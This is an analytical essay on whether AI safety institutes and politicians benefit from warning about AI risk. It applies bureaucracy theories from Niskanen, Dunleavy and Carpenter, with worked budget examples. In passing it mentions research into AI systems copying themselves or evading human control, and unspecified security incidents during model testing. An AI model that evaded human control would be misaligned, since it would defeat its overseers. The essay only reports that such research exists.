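# What governments, agencies and politicians gain from warning about AI risk

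## What is being claimed, and about which public bodies

Since 2023, several governments have founded public bodies that test advanced AI systems and study their risks, and some politicians have based part of their public case on those risks. Risk framing means presenting AI, to the public or to a funder, chiefly as a source of danger. Critics say public bodies and politicians use risk framing partly because it brings them money, powers or standing. Others reply that governments warn about AI because the evidence warrants it.

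One example is Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body that receives public money to study the dangers of AI. On 29 November 2026, its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, briefed the prime minister on growing risks in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute told him that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems. Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter the next day. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he announced a new Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. The same announcement pointed to another £500 million in the Budget for AI testing,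 cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

An institute that receives money to look for a danger reported one, and the head of government set up a committee to deal with it. This understandably looks bad to a critic, but it is harder to say exactly what wrongdoing the critic has found.

### Four different claims

People who make the charge usually assert several things at once. Applied to the letter, they come apart like this:

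1. The institute benefits from the warning.
2. The benefit caused the warning, so that directors with nothing to gain would have written a milder letter, or none.
3. The warning goes beyond the evidence.
4. The danger is unreal.

None of these follows from the one before it. For example, a public body can benefit from a warning without having given it for that reason. HM Treasury promised the institute an additional £120 million in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) on 24 October, five weeks before the letter. That money can't have been a reward for the letter, although the directors may have had the next grant in mind. Something else may also have led to both the money and the warning. Hürriyet Daily News, in *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, connected the October package with security incidents during testing that involved models from OpenAI and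 Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies. If the incidents alone would have led to a worried letter and a larger grant, the institute did benefit, but the benefit doesn't explain why it gave the warning.

Self-interest can also produce an accurate warning. An official who already has a true and alarming test result might publish it a week before the spending review because she wants funding, and the warning would still be correct. Her motive is a good reason to check the result closely, but the check may well confirm it.

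A warning can also exaggerate a real danger. Brookings, a Washington think tank, takes roughly this position in *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*. It argues that the threat to human survival is less pressing than alarmists believe, but that measures against it will become necessary as AI approaches human intelligence. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024), which is critical of the warnings, uses "technopanic" for an intense public, political and academic response to a technology, so the term can also cover an overreaction to something harmful.

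Published versions of the charge tend to mix the question of whether a warning is accurate with the question of who benefits from it. National Review's *How the Biden-Harris Administration Created an Unlawful AI Regulatory Agency* (2024) attacked the American counterpart of the British institute. It quoted Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher on the institute's staff who had put the chance of an AI takeover at 10 to 20%, and dismissed this as "apocalyptic thinking". Because large technology companies wanted Congress to write the institute into law, the article also complained of regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to steer the body meant to regulate it. The complaint about Christiano concerns accuracy, but calling an estimate apocalyptic does not show that it is wrong. The complaint about capture does concern benefit, though mainly to companies rather than officials.

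The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, has made a similar argument about jobs. *AI's real job threat is to Washington, not workers* argues that AI will reduce the need for government and that Washington is desperate to stay relevant. Even if this is right about Washington, it doesn't settle how many jobs AI will remove.

The four claims also need different kinds of evidence. Budgets and organisation charts can show that a public body benefited. To show that the benefit caused the warning, a critic needs evidence about timing and comparisons, for instance with bodies that warned even though they stood to lose by it. Only people who know the evidence on AI risk can judge whether a warning exceeds it. Whether the danger is real depends on the AI systems themselves.

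### Threat inflation and the missing referee

Scholars of national security have a term for warnings that exceed the evidence. Thrall and Cramer (2009), in *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear*, define threat inflation as an attempt by elites to create concern beyond what "a disinterested analysis would justify", in scope and urgency. Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, had already given a more detailed version in a study of how the Bush administration argued for invading Iraq. He lists four signs, any one of which is enough:

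- claims more extreme than disinterested experts would accept as plausible;
- a consistent run of worst-case assertions about questions that have little to do with one another;
- a double standard in weighing intelligence, which favours the worst case;
- circular reasoning.

Kaufmann's example of circular reasoning is that the administration treated Saddam Hussein's hostile intentions as evidence that he had weapons of mass destruction, and the supposed weapons as evidence of his intentions. Kaufmann finds all four signs in the Iraq debate. His case is stronger because he could compare what officials told the public with what their own analysts had concluded. In an October 2002 estimate, for example, intelligence analysts judged Hussein unlikely to start an unprovoked attack with such weapons.

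Warnings about AI are hard to measure against "disinterested" analysis, because most of the people who could supply it have a stake. AI companies sell the systems, institute staff depend on grants, and think tanks have donors and doctrines.

Unequal access to evidence makes this worse. The UK institute tests leading models before the public can use them. NIST (2026), the US standards agency that houses the American body, explained in May that developers often give that body models with reduced or no safeguards, and that its staff can test them in classified settings. The people who have seen the best evidence therefore often have something to gain, and outsiders can only partly check their claims. Kaufmann describes a similar imbalance over Iraq, in which the White House could publicise the intelligence that suited it and hold back the rest, and its authority gave it an advantage over independent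 critics however good their arguments were.

Thrall and Cramer concede that many scholars, including several in their own volume, find the definition imperfect. Realists, who explain the behaviour of states by their insecurity, object more strongly. They argue that leaders plan for the worst because they can't know an adversary's intentions, and that usually nobody can tell at the time which estimates are implausible. This objection is probably stronger for AI than for Iraq, since many AI warnings concern systems that nobody has built yet.

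Thrall and Cramer describe "motivated biases", which lead leaders who look self-serving to sincerely believe that they are acting for the nation. A grant could bias an institute's warning without anyone there noticing, so the evident sincerity of its staff does not refute the critics. Ordinary errors of reasoning can also lead people to exaggerate a threat from which they gain nothing.

The concept is still useful, because double standards and circular reasoning show up in what officials write, and a reader can look for them without first knowing how dangerous AI is. It also helps to ask who would resist exaggeration. The Cato Institute's *Alarums and Excursions* attributes inflated threats in US foreign policy to a few groups collecting the benefits of alarm while the costs spread so widely that nobody organises against it. AI fits that pattern less well, because the companies that would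 bear the cost of strict rules are few, rich and well organised, so there is likely to be pressure to play the danger down too. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), critics of the American centre fear that officials could mute its findings in deference to the technology industry.

### The bodies and the people

An AI safety institute is a government body, whatever its current name, that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. A developer gives the institute access to a model, often before release. Evaluators try to find out the worst it can do, such as how much it would help someone carry out a cyberattack. They want versions without safeguards because they learn little about what a model can do when it refuses a request. They separately test how well the safeguards prevent misuse. The developer can use the results to improve the product, and the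 government learns what the model can do. Institutes also do their own research and help write technical standards.

**The UK's AI Security Institute** grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce and says it began at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. It reports having £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Its researchers study the misuse of AI, whether AI systems behave as their makers intend, and whether those systems could copy themselves or evade human control. The institute describes itself as part of the science department, but its entry on the central government website lists it under the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister.

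**The US centre** belongs to the Commerce Department and has had three names. ABC News reported in November 2026 that it receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British figure. At that point it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, and officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its current mission, described in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, covers fewer risks than the British one but more trade matters. Staff are to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, look for hidden weaknesses in adversaries' systems, and guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The centre therefore arguably has more to gain from a warning about a Chinese model than about an American one. Its defenders have also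 made a commercial case for it. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) argued that companies scare customers away when they rush untrustworthy models to market.

**The security agencies** are the intelligence, defence and cyber bodies, which existed long before modern AI and do much other work. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 directs a small group of them to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*.

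**The politicians** include Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister who hosted the Bletchley summit, and Burnham, who wants an international agreement on AI safety during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. In the United States, they include Scott Wiener of California and Alex Bores of New York, state legislators who wrote AI safety bills and then ran for Congress. Donald Trump is included as a contrast, because as president he has mostly presented AI as an opportunity.

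### What there is to gain

The possible gains differ in kind, and different people collect them.

| Gain | Who could collect it | What it would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Institutes and security agencies | A larger yearly grant or a new fund |
| Staff | Institutes and security agencies | More posts, and more senior ones |
| Legal powers | Institutes, regulators, security agencies | A right to inspect models, where access now depends on the developer's consent |
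| Control over other agencies | Security agencies; the offices of presidents and prime ministers | The lead role in testing, or an institute that reports to them |
| Votes | Politicians | Support from people who worry about AI |
| Reputation | Politicians, senior officials, scientists | Credit for foresight; a leading part in international talks |
| Later careers | Individual officials and politicians | Posts in companies, think tanks or international bodies |

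Critics mention money most readily as the gain, but it goes to an organisation. De Zoete and Burnikell can't take home any of the £120 million, so critics need to explain why officials would want a large budget. One explanation comes from the economist William Niskanen, who assumed that senior officials seek the largest budget they can get.

Career incentives apply to individual officials and could make them either more or less willing to warn about AI risk. An official who hopes to work for a company later has some reason to be tactful about its products, while one who hopes to work for a safety organisation has less. The UK institute's vice-chair, Jade Leung, previously led the governance team at OpenAI, and one of its research directors, Pawan Mudigonda, came from Google DeepMind. These earlier jobs show only that people move between the institute and the companies.

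The gains can also conflict. Some observers told ABC News that closeness to the White House might bring the US centre more prominence and perhaps more funding, but the centre could lose its independence and, with it, some of its reputation. Rosenberg (2025), in *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics*, finds that both American parties have a long tradition of persuading people through fear, and that the method carries dangers as well as rewards for politicians.

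### Timeline, 2023 to December 2026

- **Autumn 2023:** The Biden administration announces a US AI Safety Institute. In November Britain hosts the Bletchley summit and launches its own AI Safety Institute.
- **March 2024:** The US institute receives a $10 million budget.
- **August 2024:** Anthropic and OpenAI agree to give the US institute access to their models.
- **January 2025:** The Trump administration revokes Biden's executive order on AI.
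- **February 2025:** The UK institute becomes the AI Security Institute.
- **June 2025:** The US institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The G7 governments issue a statement on AI and prosperity in which the word "safety" does not occur, as Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, points out.
- **April 2026:** The US centre gains a new director and loses him within days.
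- **May 2026:** The US centre announces further testing agreements with AI developers.
- **August 2026:** Congress begins asking why the US centre has stopped publishing its test reports.
- **Late September 2026:** Several heads of state issue "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", to which Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, responds for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. Trump announces that he is "officially renaming" AI "superintelligence", as IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) reports. By 30 September the US centre is using its third name, CAISSI.
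- **24 October 2026:** The British Treasury announces the additional £120 million for the UK institute.
- **29 and 30 November 2026:** The UK institute's directors write to Burnham. He calls for international agreement that humans must keep control of AI, and creates the Cabinet committee.
- **9 December 2026:** The date the British government has set for publishing a National Cyber Action Plan.

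## The view that agencies play up threats to enlarge their budgets

In *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971), the economist William Niskanen set out his theory that officials seek the largest budget they can get. He modelled a public agency much as economists model a firm, except that its head maximises the budget instead of profit. Niskanen worked as an analyst at the US Department of Defense and later chaired the Cato Institute. His former student David Weimer traces the theory partly to the failings of bureaucracy that Niskanen saw early in his career.

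Niskanen (1968) argued in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* that officials want larger budgets because their salary, reputation, power and patronage all rise with the agency's budget, and because a larger budget makes the agency easier to manage and to change. He thought this would hold even for officials who care little about pay and mainly want to do good. A researcher who joins an AI testing institute out of fear of the technology still needs colleagues and computers to do anything about it, so she too will want a bigger grant.

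### How a bureau ends up too large

Niskanen's agency, which he calls a bureau, is funded by a grant instead of by sales. A sponsor, such as a legislature or finance ministry, sets the grant. The bureau is the only supplier of its service, so the sponsor can't compare prices. The sponsor knows how much it values each level of output but not what that output costs, while the bureau knows both. The bureau offers a whole year's programme for a whole year's budget instead of selling by the unit, and the sponsor can only accept or refuse. A shop with this power could charge the most a customer would pay for a full trolley, leaving him no better off than if he had bought nothing.

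Miller and Moe (1983), in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, set out the 1971 model in a few lines of algebra. Let Q be the bureau's output, for example the number of AI models that a testing agency evaluates in a year. The sponsor values that output at

V(Q) = aQ − bQ²

Here a is roughly what the very first test is worth, and b governs how fast further tests lose value: one more test is worth a − 2bQ. In the simplest case every test costs the same amount c, so that

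C(Q) = cQ

(Niskanen's general version adds a term dQ² for costs that climb as output grows.) Because the sponsor will pay up to its full valuation, the budget equals V(Q). The head of the bureau looks for the Q that makes V(Q) as large as possible, but V(Q) has to be at least C(Q), since he must deliver what he promised. The answer depends on how a compares with c:

- If a is less than 2c, the bureau is *budget-constrained*. It expands until the budget only just covers the cost, at Q = (a − c)/b. It wastes nothing on any single test, but it runs too many of them.
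- If a is more than 2c, the bureau is *demand-constrained*. The sponsor's valuation peaks at Q = a/2b, and at that point the budget still exceeds the cost. Niskanen calls the difference "fat".

The efficient number of tests, Q, is the one at which a further test is worth exactly what it costs. If a = 100, b = 1 and c = 60, in any unit of money, then 100 − 2Q = 60, so Q is 20. Twenty tests are worth 1,600 and cost 1,200, which would leave the sponsor 400 better off.

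The bureau instead offers 40 tests for a budget of 2,400. The sponsor values them at exactly 2,400, so it has no reason to refuse, but it also gains nothing. The later tests are worth less than they cost (the last costs 60 and is worth only about 20), and this loss cancels the gain from the early ones.

If the agency found a way to run each test for 40, it would move into the demand-constrained case. It would run 50 tests, which would cost 2,000, on a budget of 2,500, and the other 500 would be fat.

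Niskanen's 1968 paper gives a numerical example in which a competitive industry, a private monopoly and a bureau face the same demand and costs. The competitive industry would produce 100 units, the monopoly 50 and the bureau about 167. The bureau would also take in nearly twice as much money as the competitive industry.

### What a warning is worth to the bureau

Suppose the testing agency publishes an alarming report that leads the sponsor to believe a is 110, though the tests are no more useful than before. The agency can now offer 50 tests, for which the sponsor will pay 110 × 50 − 50² = 3,000. A 10% rise in the sponsor's estimate of a has raised the budget by 25%. At the true value of a, 50 tests are worth only 2,500, so the sponsor has unknowingly overpaid by 500.

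This last step extends Niskanen's model. He thought officials would spend "a significant part of their time on various promotional activities" aimed at their sponsors, and that they might appeal to a public "need" or a military "requirement" that the sponsor had to meet at any cost. But as Miller and Moe point out, he took the sponsor's valuation to be the true one when he judged whether a bureau was too large. Threat inflation, by contrast, requires the sponsor to be mistaken about the threat.

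*Formal Models of Legislative/Administrative Interaction*, a survey by Gill (1995), describes a model by Jonathan Bendor, Serge Taylor and Roland Van Gaalen in which legislators can find out what a tank should cost but not how much security one more tank provides. They have to rely on a defence expert for that, and the expert may want the tank. Ministers who fund AI testing are in much the same position. They can learn the price of evaluating a model, but they mostly have to ask the evaluators how much danger the evaluation averts.

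An honest warning has the same effect on the budget. If the danger has grown and the true a is now 110, the efficient number of tests rises from 20 to 25, and the bureau still runs 50 tests on a budget of 3,000. A critic therefore can't tell from the jump in the budget whether the warning was true.

### What the theory predicts for an AI agency

If an AI safety institute behaved like Niskanen's bureau, an outsider could expect to see the following:

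1. Its warnings would bunch up before funding decisions. A warning raises the grant only if the sponsor has it in mind when setting the grant, so alarming findings would come out in those months more often than the arrival of new evidence could explain.
2. It would ask to grow in every round, whatever the evidence had shown since the last one. The head of Niskanen's bureau never reaches a size that satisfies him. He stops only when the sponsor won't pay more or the money won't cover the work.
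3. It would guard information about its costs, and ask for a lump sum for a programme instead of quoting a price per evaluation. Niskanen warned that an analyst looking for fat "should expect no cooperation from the bureau".
4. It would resist good news. In the example, a reassuring result that brought the sponsor's a back from 110 to 100 would cost the bureau 600. The institute would have reason to publish such a result late or quietly, or to move on to a different danger.
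5. It would discourage rivals, such as private testing firms or a second government tester. Niskanen expected bureaus to favour mergers and limits on new entrants, because a sponsor with two suppliers can play one off against the other.

Niskanen also expected a bureau to have allies among its suppliers, since a large bureau bids up the price of scarce inputs. For an AI institute, these allies would include researchers with rare skills, university groups partly funded by its grants, and sellers of computing power.

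Most of these signs have innocent explanations too. Finance ministries ask for evidence before they set budgets, so an honest agency will also report more then. It may keep its costs or methods secret for security reasons, and it may have more to test when AI systems become more capable every few months.

Resistance to good news is probably the most useful sign that an agency is playing up a threat, because an honest agency has much less reason to withhold a reassuring result. But any agency will want to publicize good news that reflects well on it, such as a flaw it found and got a company to fix. The results to watch are those suggesting that a danger was always smaller than people thought, since these give the sponsor a reason to buy less testing.

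### Officials may want an easy budget more than a large one

In *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets*, David Friedman asks readers to choose between two jobs. Abe has a budget of $10 million, but he must spend $9.9 million of it on paper for tax forms, which leaves $100,000 for himself, his secretary and his office. Bernie has $1 million and doesn't have to do anything. Bernie clearly has the better job, though his budget is a tenth of Abe's. Friedman concludes that officials want the surplus, which is the budget minus the lowest cost of doing the work they have agreed to do.

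The economists Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger had proposed the same change in 1974, and Niskanen (1975), in *Bureaucrats and Politicians*, accepted their criticism. According to Weimer, Niskanen was already uneasy about the original theory. In its most common case, bureaus produced too much but without waste, which was hard to reconcile with what people knew of bureaucracies.

In the revised theory an official cares about income and about the comforts of office, such as free time, pleasant conditions and other people's respect. Both depend on the bureau's output and on its surplus, which Niskanen calls the discretionary budget. Civil service rules stop the official from pocketing the surplus, so he takes most of it in the form of comforts. One of these is not having to make sure that everyone is fully employed. If β is the weight he gives to output and γ the weight he gives to the surplus,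 he aims to maximise

Q^β × (B − C)^γ

where B is the budget. With a constant cost per test, that gives

Q = (β + γ)/(β + 2γ) × (a − c)/b

An official who cares only about output (γ = 0) runs 40 tests, as in the earlier result. One who cares only about the surplus (β = 0) runs the efficient number, 20, but receives a budget of 1,600 for work that costs 1,200. An official who gives output twice the weight of the surplus runs 30 tests and receives 2,100 for work that costs 1,800.

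The revision makes false alarms more attractive. If the sponsor's a rises from 100 to 110, the surplus grows from 400 to 625, a gain of 56%, for an official who wants only the surplus, while he adds just five tests. A critic who counted evaluations would miss most of this behaviour, because the extra money would go into slack deadlines or research that the staff enjoy. The cost of each evaluation would reveal it, so that is the figure such an agency would most want to hide.

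Weimer also reports that Niskanen later allowed for officials who are zealots for their bureau's output, and that Niskanen said he had been a zealot for efficiency when he worked in government. Staff who join an AI institute out of conviction may well be zealots for its output. They would press for more testing without wanting any slack, but their budget requests could look exactly like those of the bureaucrat in Niskanen's 1971 theory. The more motives the theory allows, the harder it is to find behaviour that would count against it.

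### How much the sponsor can resist

Miller and Moe criticize the other half of the model. They find it odd that Niskanen's legislature, which has the final say on the budget, tells the bureau the most it would pay and then lets the bureau choose, which no sensible buyer does. They accept that take-it-or-leave-it offers occur, perhaps most clearly when a local school board puts a tax proposal to voters. But within a legislature, such an offer to the whole chamber usually comes from a committee, which has already looked at several options from the bureau.

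The committee can instead follow a simple rule, paying a flat price per unit and deciding how many units to buy. Congress has done something like this with weapons. When it debated aircraft for supporting ground troops, it had a price of $4.6 million per Harrier jet, and the committee could apparently have ordered any number at that price.

With the numbers used above, a committee that represents the whole legislature buys 20 tests at 60 each and pays 1,200. This is the efficient amount and half of what Niskanen's bureau gets. The bureau can't raise its budget by lying about its costs. If it claimed a test cost 70, the committee would buy only 15 and pay 1,050. Overstating the cost would bring in a larger budget only if a test really cost less than 50.

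This undermines the third prediction, that agencies guard information about their costs, since an agency in this position does best by quoting the true price. More generally, Miller and Moe find that the legislature does well if it keeps secret how much it values the bureau's services and makes the bureau state its costs first. They blame oversized government mainly on legislatures that organise themselves badly.

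An earlier reply by the economist Earl Thompson leads to a similar result. As Conybeare (1984) explains it in *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition*, a sponsor who knows nothing about costs can still refuse to pay more for any unit than the last unit is worth to it. If the bureau proposes 40 tests and the 40th is worth 20 to the sponsor, the sponsor offers 20 for each, or 800 in all. The bureau can't run 40 tests for 800, so it has to propose fewer.

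Niskanen defended his result by pointing out that legislators tend to seek seats on the committees that matter most to their districts, so a committee often wants more of a service than the legislature as a whole does. Miller and Moe show that a committee that wants the service strongly enough restores his figure of 40 tests, provided that the middle group of legislators, whose votes decide the matter, values the service about as much as the average member does.

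If the middle group cares less than that, the bureau can end up too small. In a legislature of three equal groups that pay equal taxes, the middle group will approve up to 40 tests if it receives a third of the total benefit. If it receives a quarter, it will approve only 15, which is fewer than the efficient 20, and if it receives a fifth, it will approve none. AI risk could easily be an issue like this, with a few members very worried and most not. In that case a louder warning might bring the budget closer to the right level.

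Niskanen's model also assumes that a sponsor who rejects the agency's proposed budget gets nothing, which puts the sponsor in a weak bargaining position. In Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal's model, as summarised by Gill, spending after a rejection falls back either to zero or to the previous period's level.

The agency can extract more when the sponsor's fallback is lower. If rejecting the agency's proposal would leave the sponsor with 10 tests at cost, the agency can get the sponsor to accept 30. If rejection would leave the sponsor with the efficient number, 20, the agency can't get it to accept more without first changing what the sponsor believes.

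In the table, the same false alarm raises the sponsor's a from 100 to 110 in each of these cases. The last column shows how much worse off the sponsor is for believing it, measured at the true value of the tests.

| How the sponsor and bureau settle the budget | Budget before | Budget after | Sponsor's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing offer; the official wants the largest budget | 2,400 | 3,000 | 500 |
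| All-or-nothing offer; the official wants only the surplus | 1,600 | 2,125 | 250 |
| The sponsor pays a flat price and chooses the quantity | 1,200 | 1,500 | 25 |
| The sponsor can fall back on 20 tests at cost | 1,200 | 1,800 | 100 |

The bureau gains from raising the alarm in every row. A strong sponsor gets a much smaller bureau and loses far less when it is fooled, but the bureau still has a reason to fool it. Miller and Moe's objection therefore weakens Niskanen's claim that government is too large more than it weakens the suspicion that agencies talk up threats.

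The risk of getting caught could remove an agency's reason to exaggerate threats. In the model by Bendor, Taylor and Van Gaalen, the sponsor pays to monitor the bureau and punishes deception, and Gill reports that cautious agencies then deceive less. An AI institute has a scientific reputation to lose, which should make it careful about claims that others can check, such as whether a model on sale can carry out a certain cyberattack. It risks less with claims about systems that don't exist yet, because nobody can check them for years.

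Monitoring also requires someone with an incentive to do it. Niskanen pointed out that an average congressional district pays about 1/435 of federal taxes, so it gains almost nothing when its representative uncovers waste. In his simple model, this could make the avoidable part of a service's cost about 21 times as high as it would be if the district kept the whole saving. He thought the real figure was lower, because party leaders reward some oversight. A finance ministry probably has a stronger incentive to look for waste, because it has to find the money for every department.

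Competition also weakens the bureau. Conybeare argues that bureaus offering similar services to the same sponsor lose much of their power to charge it all that it thinks the services are worth. The US centre partly faces such competition, since security agencies are building their own process for measuring what AI models can do in cyberattacks. But Gill notes that specialised staff and equipment make it harder for a sponsor to move the work elsewhere, and few bodies have people who can test the most advanced models.

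Niskanen's model also omits outside interests. Bendor and Moe (1985) criticise it for this in *An Adaptive Model of Bureaucratic Politics*, and simulate an agency whose budget depends on legislators under pressure from both the people it helps and the businesses it burdens. The omission matters a great deal for AI because AI companies are well placed to dispute a warning.

### What the tests found

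One test of the theory uses the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly the quantity a sponsor buys responds to the price per unit. Expanding raises a bureau's budget while the elasticity is above one and shrinks it once the elasticity falls below one. In the example, Niskanen's bureau could get 2,500 for 50 tests but only 2,400 for 60. A bureau that maximises its budget should therefore never operate where the elasticity is below one.

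In 1981 the economist Thomas McGuire surveyed the existing estimates. Conybeare reports that three of the studies gave a total of 19 elasticities, only six of them above one. Most of these services therefore seemed to have grown past the point where their budgets would have been largest, which a budget maximiser would never allow. McGuire suggested that the studies mostly covered local governments, whose sponsors are better informed and more involved than those of federal agencies. Conybeare thinks the bureaus may have had less bargaining power than Niskanen assumed, so sponsors could press them to produce more than they wanted.

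Niskanen used 20 American presidential elections between 1896 and 1972 to estimate how federal spending affected the vote for the party in power. He estimated that a 10% rise in real spending per person over four years reduced that party's vote by about 0.8 percentage points, and that a 10% rise in federal revenue reduced it by about 1.4. He considered this strong evidence that governments spend more than voters want, but asked for further evidence before the finding was treated as final. Even if he was right about voters, the result concerns total spending, and politicians may have caused the excess without any help from officials. In a separate test, he found that merged bureaus received larger budgets than they would have had apart, but only in some cases. This result fits his claim about monopoly more directly.

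Another approach is to ask officials what they want. In *The Budget-Minimizing Bureaucrat*, Julie Dolan (2002) used surveys and interviews from 1996 and 1997 to compare the views on spending of the US government's top career officials with those of the public. According to Government Executive (2002), the officials wanted more spending than the public did in only two of 15 areas, the environment and foreign aid. On Social Security, 47% of the public favoured an increase, against fewer than 10% of the officials.

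The officials wanted less spending than the public did even on their own agencies' work. Those at the Department of Health and Human Services, for example, wanted less than the public did for health care, child care and AIDS research, all of which their department handled, and thought extra money would be better spent on public schools.

This counts against Niskanen's view but isn't decisive. Dolan noted that people who answer surveys "hardly demonstrate fiscal prudence", so an official can want less spending than the public and still want too much. Officials also know more about current spending and about what is politically possible. And an opinion given to a researcher has no consequences, whereas a budget request affects colleagues. A better test would compare what agencies ask for with what a disinterested analyst would give them, but there is no agreed analyst to make that judgment,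 just as there is none in the dispute over AI warnings.

The evidence on pay is more damaging to the original theory. Johnson and Libecap (1989), in *Agency Growth, Salaries and the Protected Bureaucrat*, found no significant positive relationship between an agency's growth and its staff's salaries in a random sample of white-collar federal employees. Civil service rules explain why. According to *The Implications of a Protected Bureaucracy*, pay and promotion depend on time in the job, salaries follow a national plan, and adjustments usually apply to everyone at once.

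Niskanen had cited research on American public schools as evidence that salary, status and freedom of action rise with the budget. The federal finding covers only salary, and a random sample includes many junior employees, who have little say over what their agency requests. It doesn't show whether the few people at the top gain benefits other than salary.

Weimer calls the overall record mixed. None of these studies looked at a young agency that mainly produces information about danger, where Niskanen's theory would most plausibly predict threat inflation. The studies do make it hard to believe that officials in general seek large budgets to raise their own pay. The British political scientist Patrick Dunleavy proposed a rival theory, in which senior officials prefer interesting and prestigious work in a small unit to managing a large one.

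## The view that officials want influence and reputation more than money

Niskanen treats an agency as if one person at the top made all the decisions and collected the gains. *Bureaucrats, Budgets and the Growth of the State* (Dunleavy 1985) dropped that assumption, and Dunleavy developed the alternative in a 1991 book. A budget request depends on the work of many officials, but if it succeeds, even those who did nothing to get the extra money share in it. A larger budget is therefore a collective good inside the agency, and each official has some reason to let colleagues do the lobbying.

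Dunleavy borrowed a calculation that economists use for citizens deciding whether to vote. An official will fight for a bigger budget only if

p × G > C

Here G is her personal gain from the increase, p is how much her effort raises the chance of the increase, and C is the burden of that effort, which she bears whether or not the money arrives.

Seniority affects how much an official gains from a larger budget, how much he can do to secure it, and how much effort that takes. According to *The Dunleavy and Niskanen Models of Bureaucracy* (Dollery and Hamburger, 1995), lower ranks get most of the benefits of a larger budget, while their seniors bear most of the burden of securing it. Suppose an institute asks for 50 new posts. A junior analyst might become a team leader, which she values at 20 on an arbitrary scale, but her lobbying raises the chance of success by only 0.001, so its expected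 benefit to her is 0.02. The director can raise the chance by 0.3, but he already has the top job and gains only 5 from the expansion, so the expected benefit to him is 1.5. If lobbying would take him weeks of arguing with the finance ministry, he may well prefer to spend them on something else.

### Which budget?

Dunleavy also thought economists had used the word "budget" carelessly. Shaw's *Shaping Bureaucratic Reform Down-Under* sets out Dunleavy's four types of budget, and the table adds a welfare department as an example.

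| Budget | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Core | The agency's own running costs | Staff wages and office rent |
| Bureau | The core budget, plus payments to firms and individuals | Unemployment benefit; a contract with a private training company |
| Programme | The bureau budget, plus money the agency hands to other public bodies to spend | A grant to a separate public employment service |
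| Super-programme | The programme budget, plus what other public bodies spend from their own funds under the agency's control | Local taxes that councils spend on home care as the department directs |

Most of what officials might enjoy about a large budget, such as pay and pleasant conditions, comes out of the core budget, while politicians and the public mostly watch the programme budget. At New Zealand's Department of Social Welfare in 1998, benefit payments made up nearly 95% of the bureau budget, so a large rise in benefits would have brought its managers much more work and scrutiny and very little else. Dunleavy criticises Niskanen for mostly meaning the bureau budget when he explains how agencies behave, but the programme budget when he explains why the state grows.

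A smaller programme can even give officials better work. Dunleavy's example is British council housing. At the peak of the building boom in 1966–67, councils' own architects designed only half of the new council homes, and those in Birmingham spent their time drafting and supervising contracts and doing some landscaping. By 1973 the national programme had halved, and council architects designed three-quarters of the homes. Birmingham's architects were soon designing most of the city's council housing again.

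### Small units close to power

If senior officials gain little from a larger budget, they can put their effort into changing the kind of agency they run. Dunleavy assumes they want to work close to policy and power, with plenty of discretion, few layers of hierarchy and little routine management. He calls the pursuit of these things bureau-shaping. Marsh, Smith and Richards (2000), in *Bureaucrats, Politicians and Reform in Whitehall*, list five ways to do this: reorganising the agency, changing how it works, redefining its relations with outside partners, competing with other agencies for attractive work, and handing troublesome routine work to someone else. The theory predicts that large departments will tend to break up, leaving their senior staff in small, elite policy units.

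New Zealand's welfare department did almost exactly this. Its managers had wanted for years to give up the work of paying benefits, and they argued hard for moving it to a new agency. The department had 5,980 staff in June 1997, and its successor, a policy ministry, had fewer than 200 by late 1999.

But in the same reform, Department of Labour officials fought unsuccessfully to keep their employment service, because they thought policy advice suffered without information from the front line. Ministers had made the whole reform possible in a coalition agreement, and in 2001 a new government reunited the policy ministry with the benefits agency, apparently without asking officials. Shaw concludes that Dunleavy's theory overlooks both the variety of officials' motives and the power of ministers.

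Marsh and his colleagues reached a similar conclusion in Britain. They interviewed 77 serving and retired senior civil servants, many of whom had lived through the creation of the Next Steps agencies, semi-separate bodies that took over much of the government's executive work from 1988. Politicians had done more than officials to create the agencies. Some officials liked management, and the most senior ended up doing more of it than before. Officials may misremember their motives or lie about them in interviews, but Marsh and his colleagues are right that Dunleavy assumed what officials want without showing it.

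### Reputation as a source of power

In *Reputation and Power*, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter (2007) argues that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has so much power largely because its reputation among outsiders inspires both praise and fear. Companies, doctors and foreign regulators adjust to what they expect of it, and politicians invoke its image as a protector of patients for their own ends. In Harvard Gazette's *Peering into gearworks of FDA* (2010), Carpenter complained that earlier work had portrayed the agency as either purely altruistic or power-hungry.

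A reputation has several parts, and an agency has several audiences. Issues in Science and Technology's *Drug Kingpin*, a review of Carpenter's book, names four parts:

- *performative*: whether the agency gets things right;
- *technical*: whether it has the knowledge and methods to do so;
- *procedural*: whether it follows accepted procedures;
- *moral*, the fourth, which for an AI institute might include whether it puts the public before the companies.

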